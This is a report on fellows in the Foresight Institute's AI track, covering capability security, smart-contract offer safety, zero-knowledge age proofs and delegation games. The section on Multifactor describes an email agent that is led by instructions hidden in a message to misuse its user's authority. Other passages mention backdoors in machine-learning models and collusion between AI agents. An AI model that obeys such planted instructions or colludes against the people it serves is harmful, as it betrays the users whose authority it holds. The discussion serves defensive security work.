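# Fellows in the AI Track of the Foresight Institute Fellowship

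## The fellowship and the fellows listed in its AI track

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, runs the Foresight Fellowship, a one-year programme for early-career scientists, engineers and founders. The fellowship covers longevity biotechnology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, AI and computer security, and long-term futures (a strand called Existential Hope). Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded the institute in 1986, according to its *About* page. The institute admitted its first fellows in 2017.

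The AI track is small. Its fellows have worked on cryptography, decentralised social networks, online governance and alignment (making an AI system pursue what the people it serves intend or value).

### What the fellowship offers

Fellows mainly receive access to people. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Fellowship* page lists introductions to senior scientists, funders and mentors, and paid travel to one technical workshop and one Vision Weekend, the institute's annual conference. Fellows also join quarterly career calls and a seminar group where they may present their work. They get priority access to "AI Nodes", physical hubs for researchers in San Francisco and Berlin. The fellowship lasts a year, after which fellows become alumni.

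The programme has no minimum work requirement, so fellows need not produce a paper, software or a report. Its terms do not mention a salary or a research budget. In a fundraising appeal at the end of the year in which it had sixty fellows, Foresight Institute (2023) wrote that small in-house seed grants would be more efficient than matching fellows with outside funders, and asked donors to fund them. Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) had already set such grants as a goal, along with more visa sponsorship for fellows moving to the United States.

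Good work that a fellow publishes during the year is hard to credit to the programme, because somebody else has usually paid for it and Foresight's contribution may have been an introduction or a plane ticket. Foresight asks applicants for a strong record in their field, technically feasible work and an ambitious vision, so admission shows that its reviewers already thought well of the person.

### How many fellows, and how many applicants

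The Foresight Institute introduced its first class of ten fellows in *2017 Foresight Fellows Announced in Molecular Machines, Space, Longevity, Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The 2022 cohort had 40 fellows, which Foresight described as double the 2021 cohort. The 2023 cohort had 60, and Foresight accepted 30% of applications. For 2024 it could accept only 9%, because applications had risen while its capacity had fallen. It supported 43 fellows that year, according to its *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

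Foresight's own accounts differ on how many fellows it had in 2023. Foresight Institute (2023) welcomed a cohort of "60+" at the start of the year, and the year-end appeal gives sixty. Between the two, Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) gives "more than 75 fellows total". The larger number may include members of the Prodigy Fellowship, a scheme for people aged 13 to 21 that Foresight launched that year, but Foresight does not say whether it does.

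The sources also disagree about how much applications grew for the 2024 cohort. According to the year-end appeal, they doubled. According to the progress update, there were "200% more", which literally means three times as many. Sixty fellows at a 30% acceptance rate implies about 200 applications for 2023, and 43 fellows at 9% implies about 480 for 2024. That is growth of roughly 2.4 times, somewhat nearer to doubling than tripling. This calculation assumes that the fellow counts and acceptance rates cover the same people. Applications from under-21s did triple, and someone may have applied that figure to the whole programme.

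Foresight also called 2023 the fellowship's sixth year. Admitting a class every year from 2017 would make it the seventh, so Foresight either skipped a year or counted anniversaries instead of classes.

The available figure for 2025 and 2026 covers only the AI track. On its *Secure AI* page, the Foresight Institute says it supports seven fellows a year in that field. In 2023 it mentioned ten or more fellows in each of its fields, so the AI track has probably shrunk along with the fellowship as a whole. The fellowship is still recruiting, and fundsforNGOs, a site that collects funding calls, listed its call for applications with a deadline of 31 July 2026.

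### From Intelligent Cooperation to Secure AI

In 2017 the fellowship had no real AI track. Nell Watson's entry in the first class reads "Machine Ethics", and the other nine fellows worked mostly on molecules, space and longevity. By 2022 Foresight had three core technology tracks, one of which was called Intelligent Cooperation. Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Launch 2022* (2022) describes a group covering AI, machine learning, distributed computing, quantum computing and cryptography. The common idea was that software could let people deal safely with strangers. At the launch, Mark Miller of Agoric, which builds smart contracts (agreements that a program carries out), described a dream of decentralised cooperation with its own smart-contract legal system.

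AI then took up more of the agenda. In July 2023 Foresight brought about 60 researchers to San Francisco for a workshop on cryptography, security and AI, with Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, among the guests. Working groups discussed hidden backdoors in machine-learning models, collusion between AI systems, hardware security and proof of identity. That winter, Foresight Institute's *Advancing Our Mission in 2024* (2023) still used the old name, inviting applications for an Intelligent Cooperation workshop. By mid-2025 the institute was promoting its *New Tech Tree for Secure AI*, a map of possible technical routes to safe AI. The name therefore changed sometime in the eighteen months or so between the two.

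The change went beyond the name, though some of the old purpose survives. Foresight still describes the aim as using these technologies to "improve cooperation across humans and ultimately AIs". Its present priorities are computer security, automating alignment and secure multi-agent systems (groups of AI systems, or of AI systems and people, whose actions affect one another). The 2022 description of the group did not mention alignment. So a 2021 fellow who built social-networking protocols was doing work central to the track at the time, but would look like an outlier in it today.

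### Fellows, senior fellows, mentors and grantees

Foresight gives several titles to people associated with it, but only "fellow" refers to a participant in the one-year programme. The economist Robin Hanson and the chemist Lee Cronin are listed as senior fellows, and both were well established when they held the title. Mentors, who advise fellows, include Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, and John Hallman of OpenAI. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the alignment company Aligned AI, is also a mentor, not a fellow.

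A grantee receives money for a particular project. Foresight opened its AI safety grants in August 2023, for work on neurotechnology, AI security and situations with many AI systems. The first awards included $52,682 to Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö for Aintelope, a framework of cooperating agents that model human emotions, and $70,000 to Keenan Pepper for virtual worlds in which to study AI agents as part of their environment. Spending grew from an initial budget of $1 million to $1.5 million distributed in 2024. By mid-2025 Foresight was advertising $5 million a year in its newsletter (Foresight Institute, 2025), which carries fellows' news and grantees' news under separate headings.

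The distinction between a grant and a fellowship affects how much credit Foresight can take for a recipient's work. A grant provides a sum of money for a project, and the result can usually be traced to that money, which isn't possible with a fellowship. Many grantees are also organisations rather than individuals, such as OpenMined and Apart Research, which the Foresight Institute lists on its *Secure AI Grant* page.

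Isaak Freeman has probably been both a fellow and a grantee. Foresight discussed Freeman's visa in its 2022 account of the fellowship, and the grant list now includes Freeman.

### The listed fellows

The table lists the people Foresight has named as fellows in connection with Intelligent Cooperation or Secure AI. It also includes Watson, whose field was the closest thing to an AI track in 2017. The names come mainly from five sources: the 2017 announcement, Foresight Institute's archive of the Intelligent Cooperation group, the 2022 launch, and two versions of the Secure AI page. The older version, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI*, advertises a workshop in October 2025, and the newer version advertises one in September 2026. The year for Abhinav Singh, a security trainer, comes from a CV, Stackforce's *Abhinav Singh*.

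| Fellow | Cohort | Field or background | Source for the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nell Watson | 2017 | Machine ethics | Foresight Institute, first class |
| Joscha Bach | 2021 | Cognitive science and AI | Foresight Institute, group archive |
| Kate Sills | 2021 | Smart contracts | Foresight Institute, group archive |
| Christine Lemmer-Webber | 2021 | Decentralised social networks | Foresight Institute, group archive |
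| Jazear Brooks | 2021 | | Foresight Institute, group archive |
| Jamie Joyce | 2023 | Mapping public debates | Foresight Institute, 2023 update |
| Rosie Campbell | | AI policy and safety | Foresight Institute, 2022 launch |
| David Manheim | | Risk and AI policy | Foresight Institute, 2022 launch |
| Joshua Tan | | Governance of online communities | Foresight Institute, 2022 launch |
| Gaia Dempsey | | Forecasting | Foresight Institute, 2022 launch |
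| Primavera de Filippi | | Blockchain and law | Foresight Institute, 2022 launch |
| Philipp Koellinger | | Decentralised science | Foresight Institute, 2022 launch |
| Darren Zhu | | Decentralised science | Foresight Institute, 2022 launch |
| Abhinav Singh | 2025 | Security of AI systems | Foresight Institute, older page; year from Stackforce |
| Max Langenkamp | | Biosecurity screening | Foresight Institute, older page |
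| Gavin Leech | | Research consultancy | Foresight Institute, older page |
| Felix Sosa | | Computational cognitive science | Foresight Institute, older page |
| Daniele Palombi | | Game theory, multi-agent systems | Foresight Institute, older page |
| Maxx Yung | | Bioengineering, nanotechnology | Foresight Institute, both pages |
| Vivek Nair | | Applied cryptography | Foresight Institute, newer page |
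| Tianyi Alex Qiu | | Alignment | Foresight Institute, newer page |
| Mateo Petel | | Verifiable AI for science | Foresight Institute, newer page |
| Keith Patarroyo | | Physics and computation | Foresight Institute, newer page |
| Huixin Zhan | | | Foresight Institute, newer page |

A blank means that Foresight gives no year or background beside the name. Appearing at the 2022 launch doesn't establish that someone was a 2022 fellow, because Lemmer-Webber and Brooks, who were 2021 fellows, also spoke there. Foresight's 2022 report doesn't establish a fellow's year either, since it includes Watson, from the 2017 class, among the fellows with recent achievements. Joyce is listed as a fellow at the 2022 launch and again among the 2023 success stories.

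The order of names on the Secure AI page suggests who belongs to the recent cohorts. The older version lists six fellows in reverse alphabetical order by first name, from Maxx Yung to Abhinav Singh. The newer version starts with Vivek Nair, Tianyi Qiu, Mateo Petel, Keith Patarroyo and Huixin Zhan, also in reverse order, and then jumps to Yung. Foresight seems to put the newest cohort first and show six names at a time. If so, the five new names belong to 2026 and the six on the older page to 2025. Singh's CV fits this, since it lists a fellowship from January to June 2025, although the programme lasts one year. The Cosmos Institute's *Research and Fellowships* page also fits, since it describes Qiu as a current Foresight fellow. The table leaves these years empty because they are inferred only from the sorting.

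The table lists no fellows for 2018, 2019 or 2020. The closest candidate is Xiaohu Zhu, founder of the Center for Safe AGI, whose profile on The Org lists a Foresight fellowship beginning in December 2020. Foresight hosted Zhu as a seminar speaker in its Intelligent Cooperation group, but speakers are not necessarily fellows, and The Org is a directory of company staff, so the table omits Zhu.

Other fellows have worked on AI, but it is unclear whether they were part of the track. Foresight Institute's 2021 fellows included JJ Ben-Joseph, who worked on biosecurity and AI at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, and Stephen Malina, who used machine learning to design viruses for gene therapy. Yip Fai Tse, listed as a fellow in the 2022 report, wrote a paper with the philosopher Peter Singer arguing that AI ethics should take animals into account. Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute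 was a fellow in 2023. The institute's 2025 fellowship news included Jasper Götting, a research scientist at SecureBio, which had just released a test of how well language models troubleshoot virology experiments.

The general fellowship page lists Alberto Privitera and Fin Moorhouse without a focus area or year. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Fellowship* page also features talks by Nora Ammann, on resilience in an age of AI, and Dmitrii Usynin, on evaluating machine learning under privacy constraints. Foresight attributes these talks to "Fellows and Alumni", again without dates. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation spoke at the 2023 Vision Weekend in France, but the programme does not distinguish fellows from other guests.

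### Who gets a closer look

Not everyone on the Secure AI list necessarily works on securing AI. According to the Foresight Institute's *Felix Sosa* page, Sosa trained in cognitive science at Harvard and MIT, helped build tests for Google DeepMind's Gemini models, and then founded a laboratory to reverse-engineer human intelligence as a path to artificial general intelligence, which is a plan for making AI more capable. Keith Patarroyo, a research fellow in complex chemistry at the University of Glasgow, studies open-ended processes such as life and intelligence. The Foresight Institute's *Keith Patarroyo* page links to a 2026 talk calling open-endedness "the final goalpost of AI". Maxx Yung has a background in bioengineering, nanofabrication and the neuroscience of pain, according to The Org's *Maxx Yung* profile. Joscha Bach is best known for models of how minds work.

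Other fellows work on subjects much closer to the track's current title. Daniele Palombi applies game theory and market design to multi-agent systems, and the Foresight Institute's *Daniele Palombi* page lists a post at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Mateo Petel researches verifiable AI for science at Stanford, according to the Foresight Institute's *Mateo Petel* page, and Capital Factory's *Mateo Petel* speaker profile lists him as a co-founder of SupplyShield. Max Langenkamp presented SecureDNA's privacy-preserving screening for biological risks at a March 2025 event, according to pretalx's *Max Langenkamp* entry. Singh has since founded Wingback Security and trains professionals at hacker conferences, according to a speaker biography from OWASP, a software-security organisation. The public biographies of these four fellows document posts, talks and courses more than research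 results.

The 2022 group was even broader. De Filippi, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, studies blockchain law. Dempsey led the forecasting platform Metaculus. Koellinger and Zhu were interested in decentralised science, the attempt to fund and publish research outside the usual institutions, and gave a Foresight seminar on it with Joyce.

This report examines at length the fellows who meet two conditions. They must be listed as a fellow by Foresight or, failing that, in their own biography, and they must have documented work on AI safety, cryptography or secure systems that a reader can inspect, in the form of papers, software or an organisation with public output. Recent fellows who qualify include Vivek Nair, whose company Multifactor builds identity security for AI agents, according to the Foresight Institute's *Vivek Nair* page. Tianyi Alex Qiu, an alignment researcher with two best-paper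 awards according to the Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu* page, also qualifies, as does Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research according to the Foresight Institute's *Gavin Leech* page. These conditions favour people who publish, because a fellow who spent the year on classified or commercial security work could have done more and left less to examine.

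## Fellows working on cryptography, identity and secure software

Christine Lemmer-Webber, Kate Sills, Shady El Damaty and Vivek Nair have worked on limiting what strangers and their programs can do or find out. Lemmer-Webber's networking software and the smart-contract system that Sills helped build both rely on object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. The idea is decades old and is usually explained through an accident in which a company lost its billing records.

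### The confused deputy

Most computers protect files with access control lists, which record who may read or change each file. In *The Confused Deputy*, the systems architect Norm Hardy described how this kind of protection failed at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. The staff had altered it to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, including the one with the billing information, which was more access than it needed.

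Users could also ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One user typed in the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the bills. The compiler was the "confused deputy" of Hardy's title because it had authority from both Tymshare and the user, and no way to keep the two apart.

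The obvious repairs don't work very well. If the compiler refuses to write outside the user's directory, it blocks people with good reasons to send output elsewhere. If it refuses to write the billing file, somebody has to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appears in SYSX. An access list that bars the compiler from the billing file must still let it write its statistics file, so a user could name that file instead and ruin it.

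Tymshare's engineers added a command that let the compiler "switch hats" by stating whether a request relied on the compiler's own licence or on the user's permissions. This would have protected the billing information, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical "ands" and "ors".

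In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file and to nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to a file they could already write to, instead of a file name. The compiler would use the first capability for statistics and the second for debugging output. A user without a capability to the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it, even if they knew its name.

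Hardy had worried that all these references would fill the computer's storage. He reports that, in practice, capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because one mechanism replaced several improvised ones. He had built and sold such a system (he worked at Key Logic, the company behind the KeyKOS operating system), but the paper gives no measurements. Hardy has clearly influenced the Foresight circle. The institute awards an annual $10,000 Norm Hardy Prize for usable security, and Agoric, Sills's former employer, co-sponsored the first one, according to the Foresight Institute.

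The same confusion still occurs on the web. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page gets a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login automatically, much as Tymshare's operating system applied the compiler's licence. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by Lemmer-Webber and David Thompson, gives the usual defence of putting an unguessable token in the genuine form. The forged request fails because the attacker doesn't have the token. Ambient authority is permission that a program can use without pointing to it, and it can lead to a confused deputy. InfoQ treats the two terms as synonyms, but separating them is more useful.

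### From ActivityPub to Spritely

Lemmer-Webber is best known for co-writing and co-editing ActivityPub, a standard that lets separate social networks exchange posts. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, finalised ActivityPub in January 2018. The Foresight Institute described it as the most widely deployed web-based protocol for decentralised social networking as of 2020.

ActivityPub works somewhat like email, with an inbox and an outbox for each user. To post a note, a user's app sends a "Create" activity containing the note to the user's outbox. The server gives the activity and the note each a web address, looks up the recipient's inbox and delivers a copy there. Because the servers share a format, a post on a video site can appear in a microblogging app run by somebody else.

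The standard came out three years before Lemmer-Webber's 2021 fellowship, so Foresight deserves no credit for it. In *Mandy*, Jessica Tallon, who also worked on the standard, lists identity and distributed storage among the gaps it left. The Spritely Institute, which Lemmer-Webber co-founded with Randy Farmer, is trying to build what should come next. Lemmer-Webber succeeded Farmer as executive director in April 2024, according to the Spritely Institute's *News Archive*, and Thompson became chief technology officer.

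Spritely's main software is Goblins, a library for writing programs whose parts may run on different computers. The institute's technical paper, *The Heart of Spritely*, introduces the security model with a game of solitaire. On an ordinary computer the game runs with all of its user's permissions, so a malicious version could read the user's letters or upload bank details. In a capability system the game starts with no permissions and can't even draw a card on the screen. The user passes it a window, and perhaps a file for high scores. It can then display cards, read the keyboard while its window is active and, if it has the file, save a score. It can't contact the network, because nobody has given it a reference to the network. The underlying principle is that code should get only the authority its task requires, and the paper takes its statement of this principle from an article by Sills.

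The paper then presents software for a small community newspaper in which people need different powers. When the editor, Lauren, creates a post, the software returns one reference for reading it and another for editing it. She gives her friend Robert the reference for reading, so he can read the post and suggest changes but can't edit it.

Later she wants Robert to help run the site, but wants to be able to revoke his access. She gives him a forwarding object rather than the administrator's reference. The object passes his requests along, logs each one and checks a switch that only she controls. When Robert retitles one of her posts without asking, she finds the edit in the log and turns the switch off, so his next edit fails. After they talk about it, she turns his access back on.

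Under this scheme, Robert can give his reference to somebody else. That person's edits would appear in the log under Robert's name, and Lauren could cut them off with the same switch. She holds Robert responsible for whatever happens through his reference, and the software never has to check who is using it.

Robert also arranges for a schoolgirl to contribute an article while he is on holiday. She can edit the text but not publish it, and her teacher can publish it but not edit it. Plenty of publishing software has separate roles for writers and reviewers, so the paper's claim that this form of cooperation has no direct parallel in an access control system seems too strong. Robert's method is unusual because he writes a few lines of code using the authority he already has, and Lauren doesn't need to create new roles or change the newspaper's software.

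### Capabilities across a network

A well-designed programming language can prevent a program from forging references inside one computer. Spritely needs a protocol to do the same between computers, and it leads the drafting of one called OCapN, the Object Capability Network. The lower layer of OCapN connects two machines securely, either over the ordinary internet or through an anonymising network such as Tor. The upper layer lets an object on one machine send messages to an object on another, including references to further objects. If Lauren's newspaper runs on her machine, Robert's machine can use only the parts for which Lauren, or someone to whom she has delegated access, has provided a reference, and it gets no general right to run commands on her machine.

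Sending messages over long distances is slow, so OCapN is designed to reduce waiting. Suppose a program asks a remote factory object to make a car and then wants to drive it. Normally the program would send the order, wait for a reference to the car, send the instruction to drive and wait again, which takes four trips across the network. With "promise pipelining", the program sends the instruction to drive without waiting for the factory to make the car. The remote machine carries out both steps and returns the result, which takes two trips. If the factory fails to make the car, the instruction to drive it also fails, and the program can handle both errors together.

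This protection depends on the programming language, operating system and hardware underneath, where a flaw could let an attacker bypass the references. The paper, labelled an early draft, acknowledges that Goblins is only a library and can't make the language around it safe. It says that Guile, the language used in its examples, has the right basic features for confining untrusted code but needs more work. Goblins could therefore protect a user well against a hostile machine elsewhere but much less well against a hostile library on the same machine.

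People also need a way to tell one reference from another. At the London talk, Lemmer-Webber and Thompson discussed Zooko's triangle, a conjecture that no single kind of name can be readable, secure and decentralised at once. Domain names are readable and secure but depend on central registries, while Tor addresses need no registry but are long strings of letters and numbers. The speakers' answer was "petnames", which work like the names in a phone's address book. The user picks a readable name, and the software connects it to the secure address. A fake address such as "paypa1.com" wouldn't appear under the name the user chose for the real site.

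Spritely is still releasing software regularly in 2026, but the draft protocol it builds on, OCapN, keeps changing. According to the Spritely Institute, its April release of Goblins, version 0.18.0, adopted changes to the draft that made it incompatible with applications built on earlier versions. By March there were implementations of OCapN in JavaScript, Scheme and Dart. In May the institute released version 0.9.0 of Hoot, a tool for running Scheme programs in a web browser, just in time for a games competition.

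The April release also fixed a "signing oracle" vulnerability in the code that authenticates one type of connection. A signing oracle is a program that an attacker can induce to sign data they choose. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the attacker benefits from the signing key without obtaining it.

Spritely has also returned to ActivityPub. In January 2026 Tallon described a prototype that converts ActivityPub activities into messages between Goblins objects. The two fit together fairly naturally, since ActivityPub was designed around communicating "actors". But the prototype doesn't deliver posts between servers, which is the main reason to use ActivityPub. In the forum thread on *Mandy*, Tallon warned that it was not fully functional or intended for use. For now, the public relies on Lemmer-Webber's work on the older standard, ActivityPub, rather than her newer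 work.

### Kate Sills and offer safety

Sills, also a 2021 fellow, studied computer science and cognitive science at Berkeley and became lead engineer on Zoe, Agoric's framework for smart contracts. *The Decentralized Justice Broadcast*, a profile on Agoric's site, says that Sills had researched how such contracts could enforce agreements independently of any legal jurisdiction. A faulty contract of this kind is more serious than one in ordinary commerce, because the person who loses money may have no court to turn to. Zoe is meant to protect users even when the contract is buggy or its author is dishonest.

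It does so through a guarantee called offer safety. Suppose a buyer offers 3 tokens for 5 tickets. The buyer gives the tokens to Zoe, not to the contract, and states what they are offering and what they want in return. The contract can propose how to divide the assets, but before moving anything, Zoe checks that the buyer will end up with either the 5 tickets or the 3 tokens.

If the buyer ends up with *x* tokens and *y* tickets, Zoe requires that *x* ≥ 3 or *y* ≥ 5. If an arithmetic error in a contract would leave the buyer with 4 tickets and no refund, Zoe would reject that outcome. It would also reject 2 tokens and 4 tickets, although some buyers might have been happy with that deal.

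The seller has the same protection. If the seller puts in 5 tickets and wants 3 tokens, the seller ends up with 3 − *x* tokens and 5 − *y* tickets, and must have either all 3 tokens or all 5 tickets, so *x* = 0 or *y* = 0. When the buyer and seller supply everything in the trade, only two divisions satisfy both conditions. The buyer gets either 5 tickets and no tokens, which is the intended swap, or 3 tokens and no tickets, which is a full refund for both sides. A dishonest contract can therefore prevent the swap, but it can't steal either side's tokens or tickets.

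The buyer still has to trust Zoe's code. Offer safety doesn't guarantee that 3 tokens is a fair price or that the theatre will honour the tickets. A contract could also stall by never proposing a division, so the buyer needs a separate right to withdraw the tokens. But these risks are smaller and more predictable than the risk of trusting every contract's author. Most users can't read a contract's code, while one careful check of Zoe covers all the contracts that run on it.

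A team developed the framework, and Sills has since left Agoric, according to Foresight Institute's *Kate Sills* page. Sills now works as a software engineer and consultant in applied cryptography, and served on the technical review committee of the Centre for Computational Law in Singapore in 2022 and 2023.

### Shady El Damaty and proof of age

Before moving into cryptography and co-founding the identity company Holonym, El Damaty earned a doctorate in neuroscience and led a project funded by the US Department of Justice on brain activity and violence in young adults. The Foresight Institute says El Damaty was a 2023 fellow in two tracks, Intelligent Cooperation and Neurotech. El Damaty therefore belongs in the table of AI-track fellows above, alongside Jamie Joyce in the 2023 cohort.

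Holonym develops a protocol for proving facts from verified credentials without showing the credentials. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. For example, someone could prove they are old enough to enter an adult website without showing a passport, which would also reveal their name, nationality and exact date of birth, all of which the website might store.

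A zero-knowledge system would typically take three steps to prove that a visitor to a website is at least 18. First, a trusted issuer checks the visitor's passport and gives them a signed digital credential containing their date of birth, which they keep on their phone. Next, the website asks for proof of age. On 5 December 2026, someone who is at least 18 must have been born on or before 5 December 2008. The phone privately checks that the credential has a valid signature and a date of birth no later than that, then produces a short mathematical proof that both checks succeeded. Finally, the website verifies the proof using the issuer's public key and the cut-off date. The proof shows that the visitor has a suitable credential without revealing their exact age.

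If the proof system is sound, a phone without a suitable credential has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes, so the website doesn't have to trust the visitor's phone. It still has to trust the issuer, because even a valid proof is worthless if the issuer checked the passport badly. The visitor has to trust the issuer too, since the issuer has seen the document and could keep a copy.

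Checking that the person with the phone is the person in the passport is harder. A teenager could borrow a parent's phone, and the proof would still be valid. Passing on a reference was acceptable in Lauren's newspaper, where Robert was responsible for whatever happened through it, but it defeats the purpose of an age check. A website could try to catch shared credentials by requiring each one to produce a recognisable tag, but if the tag were the same everywhere, websites could use it to track people. A tag that differs from site to site reduces the tracking but makes sharing across sites harder to detect. The mathematics can hide a birth date very well, but it doesn't determine how much sharing a website should tolerate.

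El Damaty presented this kind of work at the 2023 European Blockchain Convention, and Foresight listed the presentation among that year's fellowship success stories. Holonym's *Founder & Visionary Leader in Decentralized Science and Data Privacy*, an undated company profile, describes El Damaty as a co-founder of the Holonym Foundation who is still developing the identity protocol.

### Vivek Nair and credentials for AI agents

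Nair has the most conventional security background of the four. According to the Foresight Institute, Nair began researching cybersecurity in 2015, completed a computer science doctorate at Berkeley at 22, and worked as a technical lead in cyber units of the US Department of Defense and the CIA. Nair also has many patents and patent applications for ways of authenticating users.

Nair is now chief executive of Multifactor, which is developing authentication, authorisation and auditing for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). Authentication establishes which agent is making a request, authorisation determines what it may do, and auditing records what it did. The company describes its approach as "zero trust", a term for systems that check every request, even those from inside the organisation's own network.

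Hardy's story helps explain why agents need this. Suppose a user gives an agent the password to an email account and asks it to summarise the day's messages. The password also lets the agent delete messages, send new ones and reset the passwords of other accounts. If one of the messages contains instructions from an attacker and the agent follows them, it uses the user's authority for the attacker's purposes. In the Tymshare accident, a file name played the same role as the email does here. Checking the agent's identity wouldn't help, because it really is the user's agent.

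Narrower permissions would help. An agent that can only read today's messages can't delete older ones or reset a password, even if an email tells it to. But some tasks need a dangerous combination of permissions. An agent that answers email has to read private messages and send new ones, so an attacker might persuade it to include private messages in what it sends. Authorisation can limit what an agent can do wrong, and a good audit log can show the user what happened, but the agent still has to judge which instructions to follow.

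Multifactor aims to make its technology "provably secure". In cryptography, a security proof shows that an attacker with specified powers can't break the system unless some mathematical assumption is false. It doesn't apply to attackers with other powers. For example, a proof that nobody can forge an agent's credentials would be valuable, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who sends the agent a persuasive email instead.

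## Fellows researching alignment and cooperation among AI systems

Lewis Hammond studies how an AI agent can guard its user's passwords and ignore every attacker but still get the user a bad result, because the other people it deals with have agents too. Tianyi Alex Qiu studies how an AI system and its users gradually reinforce each other's beliefs. Gavin Leech helps run a yearly survey of technical AI safety research.

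Hammond has the weakest documented link to the fellowship. Foresight Institute's *Lewis Hammond* profile lists three recordings, including a workshop talk on delegation games, but doesn't mention a fellowship, so the table above omits Hammond. This section includes Hammond because the research is close to the track's stated aim of improving cooperation among people and AI systems. The undated profile describes Hammond as acting executive director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in this area, while University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond* page, also undated, gives the title of research director.

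### Delegation games

In a delegation game, each person (the "principal") hands a decision to an AI agent, and the agents' choices together determine what everyone gets. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act as its principal would want, and a cooperation failure occurs when the agents do badly together, even if each serves its principal faithfully.

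In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the seafront to itself. If both take the motorway they score 3 each, and if both take the seafront they score 0. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. This is a cooperation failure, because they would average 4 if one took the seafront. It would be a control failure if a passenger wanted the sea view and the car took the motorway.

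The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, separates the two completely. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an agent that can cooperate or defect, with Ana's payoff written first:

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent pursues exactly its principal's goals and never makes a mistake. If Ben's agent cooperates, Ana's agent gets her 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Ben's agent defects, Ana's agent gets her 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So Ana's agent defects, and Ben's does too for the same reasons. Ana and Ben receive a total of 2, when they would have received 6 if both agents had cooperated. Making either agent more loyal wouldn't recover the missing 4, because both are already perfectly loyal.

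Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 for both agents here.
- Individual capability is the share of the available payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. It is also 1 for both.
- Collective alignment compares the agents' preferences with one another. With the scaling used in the paper's experiments, it works out at about 0.08, because much of what helps Ana hurts Ben.
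- Collective capability is how far the agents get from the selfish outcome towards the best one. Here it is 0.

They then prove an upper limit on what the principals can lose. The limit is the sum of the losses from misaligned agents, agents' mistakes and agents' inability to work together, plus a correction for differences in how principals and agents score outcomes. The paper averages payoffs, so Ana and Ben lose 3 − 1 = 2 each. In their case, the misalignment term, the mistakes term and the correction are all zero. The cooperation term is (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2, so the whole loss comes from the agents' failure to cooperate.

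The loss can be far larger. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get 100 if both agents cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one agent defected, the person it acts for would get 101 and the other person would get nothing. Both agents still defect, so the pair gets 2 out of a possible 200. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the share lost can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent, even with perfect control.

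Agents can also fail when they want nearly the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Both want high numbers, but 99 is the best reply to 100, because it scores 101, and 98 is the best reply to 99. Players who keep reasoning this way end up at 2.

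A less intuitive result in the paper is that agents can be aligned with their principals and cooperate perfectly, yet still get less for them in total. Suppose Ana's agent scores her payoffs on a scale ten times larger than Ben's agent uses, which doesn't change what either agent prefers. If the agents choose the outcome with the highest combined score, they will give Ana 5 and Ben nothing, which scores 50, rather than 3 each, which scores 33. Ana and Ben then get 5 between them instead of 6. Somebody has to decide how Ana's gains compare with Ben's, because aligning each agent with its own principal doesn't settle that.

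These measures would be hard to apply to real agents. Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment from samples of play much more easily than capabilities. An observer needs to know what agents could have achieved to judge how well they cooperate, and agents of fixed ability may never show it. The model also assigns each person exactly one agent and doesn't let people act themselves, whereas a real company might run thousands of agents and overrule some of them.

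### From games to deployed systems

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), covers a much wider range of problems. It sorts failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but can't fit their actions together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers' programs keeping prices high. The report has 44 authors, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. It names a 2019 report by David Manheim, another fellow in the track, as the most similar earlier work.

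To test miscoordination, the team ran its own driving simulations, training one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result shows that two drivers can each be competent but dangerous together. It is little evidence of how often this would happen, because the team taught the models incompatible rules. A message between the cars would probably prevent the failure, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating.

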